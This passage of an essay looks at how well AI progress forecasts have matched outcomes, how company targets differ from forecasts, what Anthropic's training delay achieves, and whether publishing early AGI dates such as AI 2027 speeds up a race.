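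The company heads' recent record is quite good, though. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, expecting much less progress than occurred. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. For the most part, only company heads were too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who heard them predict something in six months, and allowed six to 18 months, would have forecast well.

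One of the most aggressive forecasts was also among the most accurate. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described superhuman AI arriving within about three years, and events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in their scenario. Some of Todd's other comparisons show how large the errors were:

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
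| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours long by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems (Todd himself) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

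Forecasters did better on some other questions. Most were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey about 2025 alone and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. On a test of computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The median was far off only on a cybersecurity test, where it missed by 20 percentage points.

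The ranking of the groups may not last either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on short-run questions in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Progress was unusually fast during Todd's 18 months, so anyone who habitually predicted fast progress would have looked accurate, whatever their reasons.

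A good score also doesn't show that company heads are unbiased, because, unlike superforecasters, they control much of the spending that determines whether they are right. Suppose one privately expects a new system in 24 months but tells investors 18. They give her more money, and the system arrives in 21. Her forecast was three months too early, although she exaggerated by six. If she had raised enough to finish in 18 months, her forecast would have looked perfect.

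Company heads also see unreleased models and know their own plans, so they can be more accurate than outsiders and still slant the dates they give. Distinguishing the effect of inside knowledge from that of slanting would require comparing what they tell investors with their private planning documents, which are rarely public.

Applying Todd's rule to AGI is also risky. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. If long forecasts overrun in the same proportion as short ones, taking up to three times as long as predicted, it would arrive in two to nine years. If they slip by the same amount, up to 12 months, it would arrive in two to four. Todd's scoring can't show which is right, because no AGI forecast has been open long enough to test.

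### Targets

OpenAI's target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though when Altman announced it in October 2025 he said the company might fail completely. A target is what an organisation is trying to do, and unlike a forecast, it doesn't estimate the chance of success. Managers may set a target they expect to miss, because people work faster towards an ambitious date.

A forecaster who learns that a project is six months behind should move her predicted date back by about six months. A manager with a target date may instead keep it and assign more people and computing power to the project, which makes the target more likely to be met. Similarly, SEMATECH's 1994 roadmap wrongly predicted three-year chip generations, but the consortium met its goal of two-year generations.

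An investor who treats March 2028 as OpenAI's forecast could therefore be badly misled. If OpenAI's managers privately put the chance of meeting that target at 30%, it might still be useful to them, but she would be wrong to plan as if they were likely to meet it. She should ask how likely they think they are to meet it and what they would do if they fell behind.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met an earlier goal, an "automated research intern", but it had chosen both the goal and the standard for meeting it. Chipmakers had less freedom to judge their own success, because anyone with the right microscope can measure a transistor.

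### When an early date leads to delay

An AI company that expects dangerous capabilities soon may decide to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei gave the speed of recent progress as one reason for slowing down. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted this, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

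He argued that six weeks is substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. But the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

These two views are compatible, because a dangerous capability exists as soon as any company has it. Suppose Anthropic would have reached such a capability a week before its closest rival. If only Anthropic is delayed, by six weeks, the capability arrives one week later and Anthropic is five weeks behind that rival. If Anthropic would have come second, its delay does not change when the capability first appears. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, so it may make up some of the time.

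Amodei has said he hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels. If such delays last two to three days each and add up, gaining one year would take roughly 120 to 180 of them. Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He favors pausing AI research at companies as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

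The delay could still matter if others copied it. If every leading company postponed its next model by six weeks, the capability would arrive closer to six weeks later. Amodei believes good practices do spread this way. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Thezvi accepts that this happens, but argues that Anthropic also makes its rivals race faster by competing with them to build superintelligence.

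Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to WPXI. Other news may have moved the price, and one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors judged the announcement. But investors may take a warning about powerful AI as a sign that the company is close to building it. If so, a forecast that persuades a company to wait could also bring it more money to spend when it resumes.

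### Whether publishing early dates feeds a race

Some people worry that publishing early dates for AGI makes AI more dangerous, even when the aim is to warn about it. A company that reads that AGI may be two years away could decide it has no time for careful testing, and a government could decide it must beat China. *AI 2027* is an obvious example because it put an early year in its title and described a race.

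Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their scenario, AI 2027, was "not a recommendation or exhortation", and that they aimed to predict accurately and start a wide discussion of how to steer AI towards a good future. They wrote two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows. They noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The people best able to speed up AI had therefore already heard early dates, mostly from each other, while many voters and officials had not. If independent forecasters kept quiet, the public would hear forecasts mainly from people who profit from the technology.

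The scenario probably didn't cause much of the progress that followed. AI companies usually have to order computing power a year or more ahead, so when the scenario appeared in April 2025, they had already ordered most of what they would use over the next year. It could have influenced their orders for 2027 and later more, but nobody has measured this.

For somebody who wants more time to prepare, the case for publishing a scenario depends on two unknowns: how much the investment it attracts would speed up AGI, and how likely it is to persuade governments to delay AGI. Suppose the investment would bring AGI forward by one month, but the scenario may also persuade governments to delay it by a year. Publishing gains time on average if the chance of that delay is above one in twelve, or about 8%. If the investment would bring AGI forward by only three days, a 1% chance is enough. But the scenario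 might instead persuade a government to join the race. If the chance that this brings AGI forward by a year equals the chance of a year's delay, the two effects cancel out, and AGI still arrives sooner on average because of the extra investment.

How a forecaster publishes a date matters too. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. By then, many readers had seen only the title. Leading with the whole distribution would have given readers just as much warning that AGI might come soon, and given companies and governments less reason to think they had only two years to win.
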